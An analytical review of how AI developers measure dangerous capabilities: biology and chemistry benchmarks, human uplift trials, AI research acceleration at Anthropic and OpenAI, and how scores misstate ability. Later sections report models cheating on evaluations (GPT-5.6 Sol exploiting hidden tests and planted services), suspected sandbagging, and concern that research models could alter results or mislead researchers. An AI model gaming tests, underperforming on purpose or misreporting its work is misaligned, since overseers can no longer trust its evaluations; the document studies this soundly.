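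OpenAI's two earlier Critical tests show how hard it is to build a good stand-in. In one, the model saw five candidate proteins, only one of which would attach to a target. GPT-6 Astra scored 0%, while picking one at random would be right 20% of the time, so the score cannot simply reflect biological knowledge. OpenAI had not told the model how many would attach, so it may have chosen several or none. In the other test, the model designed DNA sequences that other AI models then scored, so a high score could have come from copying those models' mistakes. OpenAI is retiring both tests.

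Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's models are better at design than these scores imply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models can design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code, and that they matched or beat specialised biology models on most of the paper's design and prediction tasks. In laboratory tests with the company Onava, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so GPT-6.2 did not produce the laboratory results alone.

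That help matters more for giving scientific credit than for assessing danger, because an attacker could use specialised models too. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools, which found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. A threshold should therefore be based on what a general model can do together with such tools. OpenAI's evolution task accounts for this by giving the model access to several families of them.

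Making a weapon takes much more than designing a protein that attaches to a target. Chan and colleagues describe a series of separate achievements that starts with predicting a protein's structure, continues with designing a protein and writing a whole genome, and ends with producing a living organism with dangerous properties. Specialised genome models have designed 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, but no published study has reported a new AI-designed human pathogen that worked in a laboratory test.

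OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) keeps the High and Critical tests separate and adds a group of "additional informational assessments". Turner describes two exploratory tests from the card. In Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and originality separately. Both tests are meant to measure scientific judgment, which the older tests mostly leave out.

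OpenAI again placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High. Thezvi reports that the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the High tests and slightly better on the Critical tests, and suspects that it recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. Small drops on nearly saturated tests are weak evidence for this, since chance or a change in refusals could also cause them. OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology, and is developing four scenarios to help it plan safeguards.

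### Chemistry

Developers publish far less about chemical weapons than about biological ones. OpenAI has a single category for both, but all the High and Critical tests it reports for GPT-6 Astra are biological. It prioritizes biology because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the biological results as indicators for the whole category.

This is a sensible order of priority but a weak way to measure chemical ability. A model could improve quickly in chemistry while its virology scores stayed the same, and none of OpenAI's four High tests would detect the improvement. GPT-Rosalind-6's results give some reason to expect uneven progress. It scored 49.6% on a test of medicinal chemistry, up from 28.9% for the previous Rosalind model, while several biology scores hardly moved. The chemistry test concerns drug development, so it does not measure whether the model could help with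 a weapon.

The older research that Chan and colleagues review also suggests that chemistry deserves separate tests. Two systems built on GPT-4, ChemCrow and Coscientist, planned chemical reactions and carried them out on automated equipment. In another project, researchers used an AI model made for drug discovery to generate tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules within hours. Proposing a molecule is much easier than making it, and the researchers did not have to show that the molecules could be made or would work as weapons.

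### From written answers to laboratory work

The main objection to all this evidence is that someone who can answer questions about an experiment may still be unable to perform it. Chan and colleagues make this point about the VCT, and conclude from controlled laboratory studies that tacit knowledge and physical skill remain substantial barriers. An attacker also needs a laboratory and sensitive materials, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that access to these remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

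One reply is that the newer tests come closer to real work. Rebuilding a research tool, directing a robot and designing a protein that attaches to its target all require a model to produce something that works. Automated laboratories may also reduce the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that researchers overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier and that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus. Only trials with people can establish whether novices would succeed with that guidance.

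The reply is strongest for computational steps, where the test and the real task are nearly the same. It is much weaker for growing, handling and testing an organism, because the published tests mostly replace this work with written questions or simulations. The evidence therefore supports treating current models as capable assistants for someone who already has a laboratory and some training, but it is less informative about whether they could make up for the lack of either.

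The same distinction affects Anthropic's two thresholds. Troubleshooting questions are relevant to CB-1, but they need support from trials that include people with only basic technical training. The objection about laboratory work is weaker for CB-2, because a well-resourced team already has people with laboratory skills. However, a question set can only include problems its writers can already answer, while the team would need its missing specialist to solve problems that nobody has solved. Design tasks with unpublished results and long sessions with leading researchers come closer to measuring that ability, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have so far done less well on them than on the troubleshooting questions.

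## How much does a model add to what a person can do?

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to use either a model and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders mark the results without knowing which group produced them, so their expectations don't affect the marks. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so if the results differ by more than chance can explain, the model is probably the cause.

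The word "uplift" implies that the model helps, but some trials find no improvement or even a decline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term as a main label partly for this reason.

### Differences and ratios

Researchers can state uplift as a difference or as a ratio. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ is the rate without it, then:

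difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ / p₀

Suppose 1% of people can complete a task with the internet alone and 3% can with a model. The difference is 2 percentage points, but the success rate has tripled. If a model instead raises the rate from 60% to 80%, the difference is 20 points and the ratio is only 1.33. The difference shows how many more people would succeed, which is 20 out of every 1,000 who try the first task. The ratio is unreliable when very few people succeed without the model, because one more success among people without the model can halve it.

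Some studies report a third measure, the odds ratio, which readers can mistake for the ordinary ratio. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models were "4.16×" more accurate than novices without them. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a difference of about 12 points and a ratio of about 3.4. The odds of success, p / (1 − p) for an accuracy of p, rose from 5/95 to about 17/83, a factor of 3.9. Rounding explains the remaining gap from 4.16.

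### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks: pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, a stand-in for building a virus from its genetic code. Participants got safety training, a goal for each task and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. They could try each task as often as they liked.

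The researchers gave 77 participants internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before handing them over, so the assessors could not tell which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Two more completions in the model group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, higher than the rate in the group without models.

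The researchers had expected many more completions, with success rates of 18.8% (about 14 people) without models and 40.4% (about 31 people) with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without models and 27% with them.

With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If five people in the internet group finished, 13 in the model group would have had to finish for the improvement to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

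The result is more informative as a difference in success rates. A standard calculation from the same nine completions gives a range from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better, so the 15-point improvement that forecasters expected is very unlikely for these participants and models. But the forecasters also expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial cannot rule that out.

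The separate tasks give some evidence that models helped. In the model group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, and the model may have affected who stayed.

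Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model to use more of the data. They estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is for a single task and is separate from the one for the core sequence, although the two intervals have the same upper end. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a multiplier above about 2.6 on a typical task unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

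The researchers also recorded how far each participant got. A larger share of the model group completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Models may therefore have helped people start and make progress even if they did not help them finish within eight weeks.

### Trials with written plans and questions

Uplift has been larger on written and computer tasks, where participants do not have to carry out the work by hand. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models did better than those without on seven of eight benchmarks. Both groups had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7% and those without scored 5.1%. Novices with models did not do better on a long virology task, but both groups received the key scientific paper for it, which may have reduced the need for a model's help.

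The study had 57 participants, ten of whom answered most of the written questions. These ten alternated between working with and without models instead of having each task randomly assigned to one condition. Alternating controls for differences in ability between people, but it protects less well than random assignment against one condition getting harder questions by chance.

Developers have used trials in which people write a plan for an attack and specialists grade it. OpenAI ran one with GPT-4 and 100 participants, half biology experts with PhDs and half students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts gained 0.88 points and students 0.25, which Chan and colleagues describe as at most a mild gain and not statistically significant.

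Anthropic's best-known trial contributed to its decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps an attacker would need to complete.

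Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift, but the groups were so small that one unusually good or bad plan could shift the result. In a group of eight, raising one plan's score by 40 points raises the average by five. A small trial can point to a possible risk, but it is poor evidence that a model is safe.

Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, and it did not claim that the trial proved the model dangerous. Its policy required the safeguards unless the company could show that a model was well below the threshold. Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training.

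In 2026 Anthropic ran a planning trial with Claude Mythos Preview and biologists with PhD-level expertise. Those with the model scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. No plan was fully viable. The trial shows that a newer model can help experts write better plans, but not that it would help a novice in a laboratory.

### Trials in cybersecurity

Researchers are starting to use the same method to study cyber attacks. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running uplift studies, one of whom was working on a cyber trial. This specialist was most concerned about whether the practice networks were realistic enough for any uplift found in the trial to hold outside it.

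Uplift trials in this field would measure how much a model helps a human attacker, which AISI's cyber ranges did not, because the models attacked those networks alone. A trial could compare experienced attackers with and without a model, or compare novices using a model with the model working alone. Some results may never be published. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the specialists, three were not expected to be published because of commercial or security concerns.

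### What can go wrong in a trial

The measured uplift depends on what the control group can use. OpenAI's thresholds use a 2021 baseline and Anthropic's use a 2023 baseline, but a control group today has a newer internet. Search engines now include AI answers, and researchers who leave those answers on may underestimate what a model adds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for these tests, notes that some trials limit the control group to 2023-level online resources. It also warns that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours.

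To keep the internet group from using AI, Hong and colleagues supplied the computers, blocked AI websites and forbade study outside the laboratory. In an exit survey, four of the group's 76 people admitted to occasional AI use, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Paskov and colleagues' specialists suggest an "amnesty" at the end of a trial, so that people can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

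Participants also differ in how well they use models. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might get little from a model but do much better after six months of practice. Researchers can measure this skill beforehand and balance the groups by it, or train everyone. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training before assigning them to groups. That may suit a trial about ordinary novices, but a determined attacker could practise for much longer.

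Motivation is harder to reproduce because researchers cannot recruit terrorists and instead use students or professionals who have no wish to cause harm. They can offer bonuses for success, but a larger bonus also gives the control group more reason to cheat.

Participants know whether they can use a model, which may affect how hard they try. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), for example, five people reproduced the results of 20 papers, with and without AI agents. They were faster with the agents, but they were also co-authors of the study, so their expectations may have influenced the result. The researchers published detailed logs of the sessions so that others could check them.

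Models can change during a trial. Halfway through planning the cyber trial, the specialist noticed that the same model had begun refusing more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as soon as they came out, so the result reflects a changing set of models. That is closer to what an attacker would have, but it makes it impossible to isolate the effect of any one model.

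Trials also take much longer than release schedules allow. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher on the trial says that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. He proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether cheaper benchmarks predict what people can do. Developers would rely on the benchmarks between trials. As he acknowledges, this works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which it cannot do once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

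Safety rules limit what a trial can test. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried one product through the whole process. They also supplied the laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. These choices could make the trial easier or harder than a real project. A trial also usually covers only one route to a weapon, and a model that doesn't help with that route may still help with another.

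Some researchers doubt that small trials should test for statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, recommends describing in detail how a model helps or misleads people. For instance, the AI's false statements about the laboratory equipment confused the study's volunteers. Such descriptions can explain why people fail, but a developer whose threshold depends on "significant" help still needs an estimate of how much the model adds. Hong and colleagues' record of each step provides some evidence of both why people fail and how much the model adds.

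### Did the models add little, or did novices use them badly?

The laboratory result may mean that models in mid-2025 added little to practical work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping. In the assembly task, people with models asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials.

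Those mistakes do not show that manual skill is the obstacle, because choosing DNA fragments is desk work that a more accurate model could do better, even if the user became no more skilled. More than half of the internet group also grew cells without a teacher, although the researchers had expected this to depend heavily on practical experience.

The other explanation is that the novices didn't get all the help the models could give. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the group with access to models never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. Zhang and colleagues also found that models often did better alone than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%.

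Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells. This is only weak evidence against this explanation, because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help. The amount of use is also a poor measure of how well participants used the models.

Both explanations probably apply, but to different tasks. The models' errors held people back in DNA assembly, while better use of photographs might have helped with growing cells. The second explanation is more worrying for a developer, because people can become better at using a model after its release, and other companies can build tools that make it easier to use. Researchers could test the second explanation by adding a third group whose members first practise with the models for several weeks. If that group did much better than the briefly trained one, the original trial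 would have underestimated what the models could add.

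## Can the model do AI research?

Developers treat AI research as a dangerous ability because faster progress leaves less time to deal with every other danger. At AISI's five-month doubling time, a two-hour cyber time horizon would grow to about 10.6 hours in a year. If automated AI research doubled that pace, the horizon would reach about 56 hours, and defenders would have the same year to prepare. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that how fast progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase.

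A model that does research could also interfere with it. In its GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI raises concerns that a model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. This work might look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but it could weaken the safety measures that OpenAI uses for later models. The tests for self-improvement don't measure a model's propensity to interfere, only its ability to do useful research.

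### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI used five tests to judge whether GPT-6.2 was as useful to OpenAI's researchers as a mid-career engineer, the standard used in its High threshold. It divides the tests into an initial and a secondary stage.

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why a past OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs |
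| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program for an OpenAI chip (a kernel) that does a calculation faster than a reference version and gives the same output |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Cut the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve a trained model at a given task through further training, within a fixed budget of time and computing power |
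| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on data from a machine-learning competition, then make predictions that OpenAI ranks against reference solutions |

The debugging test is closest to a research engineer's ordinary work, because the failures come from real experiments. But OpenAI needs to know the cause of each failure to mark the answers, whereas a researcher with a disappointing result often does not know whether there is a mistake to find or the idea was wrong.

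KernelGen and NanoGPT are easier to score because graders only need to check whether the model saved time. Faster kernels also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. NanoGPT's main weakness is that it uses a small language model. The tested model can try many ideas on it with little compute, but an idea that works there may fail on a large model. PostTrainBench Lite tests judgment more directly because the fixed budget forces the model to choose which experiments to run.

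In July 2026, none of the three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reached High for self-improvement. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and called it the first model at that level it had released externally, so GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had not reached High. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High either, although EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that it has the same ratings as GPT-6.2 Astra in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

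General ability probably does not explain the different ratings. Mowshowitz notes that the two GPT-6.2 models score very close together on OpenAI's combined index of capabilities but differ substantially on several individual tests. He calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump and criticises OpenAI for showing little curiosity about scores that fell. A model can therefore improve greatly at one part of research without improving at every part.

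The threshold describes an effect on OpenAI's researchers, which none of the five tests directly measures. To measure it, OpenAI would need to compare teams that use the model with similar teams that do not. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company. That is reasonable for OpenAI's own decision, but outsiders lack that experience and cannot rerun tests based on private experiments and chips.

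### Anthropic's measurements

One of Anthropic's tests asks Claude to make a piece of AI training code run faster. In May 2025, its model made the code run about 3 times as fast as the original. In April 2026, a newer model made it run about 52 times as fast as the original.

This is strong evidence that Claude has become better at optimising code, but weaker evidence that it can do AI research, because Anthropic chose the program and the goal, and Claude could measure its progress by running the code. The speed-up also depends on how inefficient the original code was, and code that engineers have already spent months improving has much less room for improvement.

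Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The estimate covers real work rather than a test, but "leads" does not mean that Claude works without human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate depends on how well Claude can judge who led it. Leading 26% of the work also does not necessarily produce 26% of the progress, because a routine engineering task can take as much time as choosing a new research direction.

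Staff estimates are higher still. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought, on average, that it made them around 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR collected the figure from informal polls and interviews and regards it as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

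### Scored tasks and open-ended research

A scored task's designers have already done part of the research by picking a question, deciding what counts as success and making sure that a computer or a specialist can recognise it. In open-ended research, the researcher has to make those decisions, tell an interesting surprise from a software bug and know when to give up on an idea.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 with research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

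This study is consistent with the engineering tests, since the agents could do the work but did not produce research that the authors would accept. Two cases are too few to show how often that happens. Agents that produced acceptable research half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The original authors know their questions best, but they had already answered them in their own way and may have been hard to satisfy with a different approach. Both developers have also released stronger models since July.

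Anthropic saw a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5.2 when it tested the model on other kinds of science. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of two exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. Specialists had 16 hours for the task with Claude's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5.

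Sixteen hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate the model made the work more than seven times as fast. This speedup was not measured, because nobody did the same task without Claude. Whatever time the model saved, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

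### From faster tasks to faster progress

Even a very large speed-up on one task may have little effect on a whole project. Let f be the share of the project's time that goes to work the model can speed up, and let s be how many times faster that work becomes. If the amount of work stays the same and the steps follow one another, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose work like Anthropic's training-code task takes up 40% of a project's time. Speeding up that work threefold would make the whole project 1.36 times as fast, and speeding it up 52-fold would make the project 1.65 times as fast. Even if the model did that work instantly, the project would be only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% would take as long as before.

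Under the same formula, the staff's estimates can be consistent with a much smaller gain for the company. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the overall pace would double.

The rest of the work includes deciding what to try, waiting for experiments to run, and checking the results. Kirgis and colleagues found the agents lacking at deciding what to try. A model can write code for ten experiments in the time a person needs for one, but the company may not have enough chips to run all ten. Checking may become more important as models do more research, because the altered results that OpenAI worries about could look like ordinary work. A company could save time by checking less, but it would then be more likely to build its next model on a mistake.

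The formula can also underestimate the benefit. When an experiment becomes easy to set up, researchers may run ones they would previously have skipped, and some of those may lead to better methods. AI can also help researchers get more out of scarce chips by writing faster kernels or choosing experiments more carefully. Task scores alone don't measure the net effect. The best evidence of it is how quickly a developer's models are improving.

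### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to answer this question. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR studied computing power, staffing and the test scores of released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but the estimate varies considerably depending on the method and which models are included.

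| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times | Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* |
| Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Infobae |
| METR, using Anthropic's combined index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The Indian Express |
| METR, using other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
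| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 times | Lorica |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | Infobae |

METR's 1.9 is higher than the figure in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz says someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

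METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. At that share, if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. Lorica adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

There are good reasons to think the true acceleration is smaller. METR says that its measure favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional. Mowshowitz suggests in his GPT-6.2 commentary that part of Anthropic's faster improvement may come from catching up with OpenAI, which it used to trail on a similar index. The drop to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

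The acceleration could also increase. METR saw no significant shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

These estimates matter because Anthropic's AI research threshold includes a sustained doubling of progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research. In its September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic found that it had not met the threshold. It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.2 in November, days after METR published its report. Mowshowitz objects strongly to the November decision. METR's Ajeya Cotra has said that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appears to have crossed the threshold.

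METR's numbers alone are not enough to tell whether the true value is above or below 2, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also uses the pace of progress from 2023 to 2025 as its baseline. If that was a slow period, METR's test is easier to pass than the policy's, which uses the fastest pace Anthropic sustained without significant help from AI.

The parties may also disagree about what counts as automated research. According to Infobae, METR found that Anthropic's research advances mainly through people working with AI rather than AI working alone. METR's 80% estimate meets the "large part" requirement if that assistance counts, but probably doesn't if only independent work by AI counts.

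Cotra's reading is most convincing for the part of the policy that covers what Anthropic "expects", which the company also relied on in its share prospectus. A pace near 2, with no clear obstacle ahead, is a good reason to expect a doubling. The card's "not met" is therefore best read as a judgment about Mythos 5.2, and offers little reassurance about the models Anthropic is developing next.

Readers can check only part of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up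 would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

His argument is a good reason to keep some methods secret, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes that judgment more credible. The study covers only Anthropic, so it cannot show whether GPT-6.2 Astra has accelerated research at OpenAI, where the published evidence for the High rating still comes mainly from the company's own tests.

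## When does a score misstate what a model can do?

If a test score is too low, a developer may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. If it is too high, the developer may restrict a model that people could have used safely, and the score will barely rise when a later model does gain the ability. One test can contain both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Scores that come out too low

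Small token budgets, broken tools, weak prompts and faulty tasks all lower a score. OpenAI stopped using OPQA, an older test of AI research ability, partly because a review found that some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions. If 10 of 100 tasks are impossible, a perfect model scores 90%, and testers may mistake the missing 10 points for a limit of the model. A grader that rejects correct answers has the same effect, and this limited scores on SEC-bench Pro.

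A wrong setting can go unnoticed because the resulting score looks plausible. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. It revised them on September 22 after finding that it had misconfigured the runs.

### Counting refusals

Refusals lower a model's score if testers count them as wrong answers, but other ways of counting them can also misstate what the model can do. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30. It scores 50% if testers count the refusals as wrong and about 71% if they leave them out. The 71% is too high if the model would have done worse on the questions it refused than on the ones it answered.

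| What testers do with refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Leave them out | 50 / 70 | 71% |
| Count them as right | 80 / 100 | 80% |

When a model refuses some questions, its real ability depends on how many of them it could have answered correctly. Suppose it gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30. If it could have answered a share q of the refused questions correctly, its score without refusals would be (50 + 30q) / 100. Counting refusals as wrong assumes that q is 0 and gives a score of 50%, while counting them as right assumes that q is 1 and gives 80%. Leaving them out gives 71%, which assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others.

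That assumption is often doubtful, because models refuse the questions that look most dangerous rather than a random selection. If those are also the most specialised, the model might have got only 9 of the 30 refused questions right. Its real score would then be 59%, and leaving out the refusals would overstate it by 12 points. But a model may refuse easy textbook questions because they mention a notorious virus. If it could have answered 27 of the 30 correctly, its real score would be 77%, and leaving out the refusals would understate it.

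Counting refusals as right gives a safe upper limit, but that limit can rise even when the model has learned nothing. Suppose a new version has the same knowledge but refuses 15 more questions on a 100-question test, of which the old version got ten right and five wrong. The upper limit rises from 80% to 85% because the five wrong answers now count as right. OpenAI saw this with GPT-6 Astra, which refused more often than earlier models on some of the biology tests. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of the model's refusal-adjusted scores mostly to safety training.

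Refusals make a model's score uncertain by as much as the share of questions it refuses. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's two figures for Astra are 55.8%, which counts refusals as wrong, and 63.1%, which counts them as correct. The gap implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions, and excluding those would give a score of about 60%. All three scores are far above the 31% threshold, so the way refusals are counted doesn't affect the conclusion. It does affect the conclusion on the tacit-knowledge test, where Astra refused far more questions.

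### Scores that come out too high

A lenient grader does the most damage when the real success rate is low. If a model succeeds at a rate s, and the grader accepts every real success but also passes a share f of the failures, then:

measured score = s + f × (1 − s)

If a test counts 5% of failed attempts as successes, a model that succeeds 80% of the time scores 81%, which hardly matters. But a model that never succeeds scores 5%, and testers could mistake that for the first sign of a dangerous ability.

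AI graders make both this kind of mistake and the opposite kind. In one of its monitoring tests, OpenAI read the runs in which one of two AI judges had apparently missed misbehaviour by Astra. Most of these apparent misses turned out to result from flaws in the test, including disagreements between the judges about what had required the user's permission.

A test can also leak information about its answers. In OpenAI's retired protein-binding test, some unfinished versions of the model worked out from the name of a test setting that only one of the five candidates would attach to the target. If a model has to name exactly the right set of candidates, this hint cuts the possible answers from 32 to five and raises the chance of a correct random guess from about 3% to 20%.

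Some tests deliberately give the model feedback from the hidden test data. MLE-Bench Revised, for example, lets the model submit up to three solutions and see how each one scores. This resembles a real machine-learning competition, but the model may keep a solution that scored well only by luck.

Cheating is harder to deal with because the model looks for a way around the task. To measure how often this happens, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym and planted a second hidden string in the software that runs the test. Reaching that string required an attack outside the assigned task, about as hard as one of ExploitGym's easier problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, run at maximum reasoning effort and without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack to reach the second string in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem without cheating in 1.3% of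 runs. If the grader had accepted either string, Sol could have outscored Astra by cheating.

OpenAI warns that Astra's result of zero comes from two planted services in unusually difficult tasks and is weak evidence about other settings. Testers can check any benchmark in a similar way, by including tasks they know to be impossible. A model that "solves" one has cheated or found a fault in the grader.

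### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

Cheating had the largest effect in METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's time horizon is like AISI's, but it covers software tasks instead of cyber tasks and uses a success rate of 50% instead of 80%. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

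METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Its estimate of Sol's ability depended almost entirely on how it treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

| What METR did with runs that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
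| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

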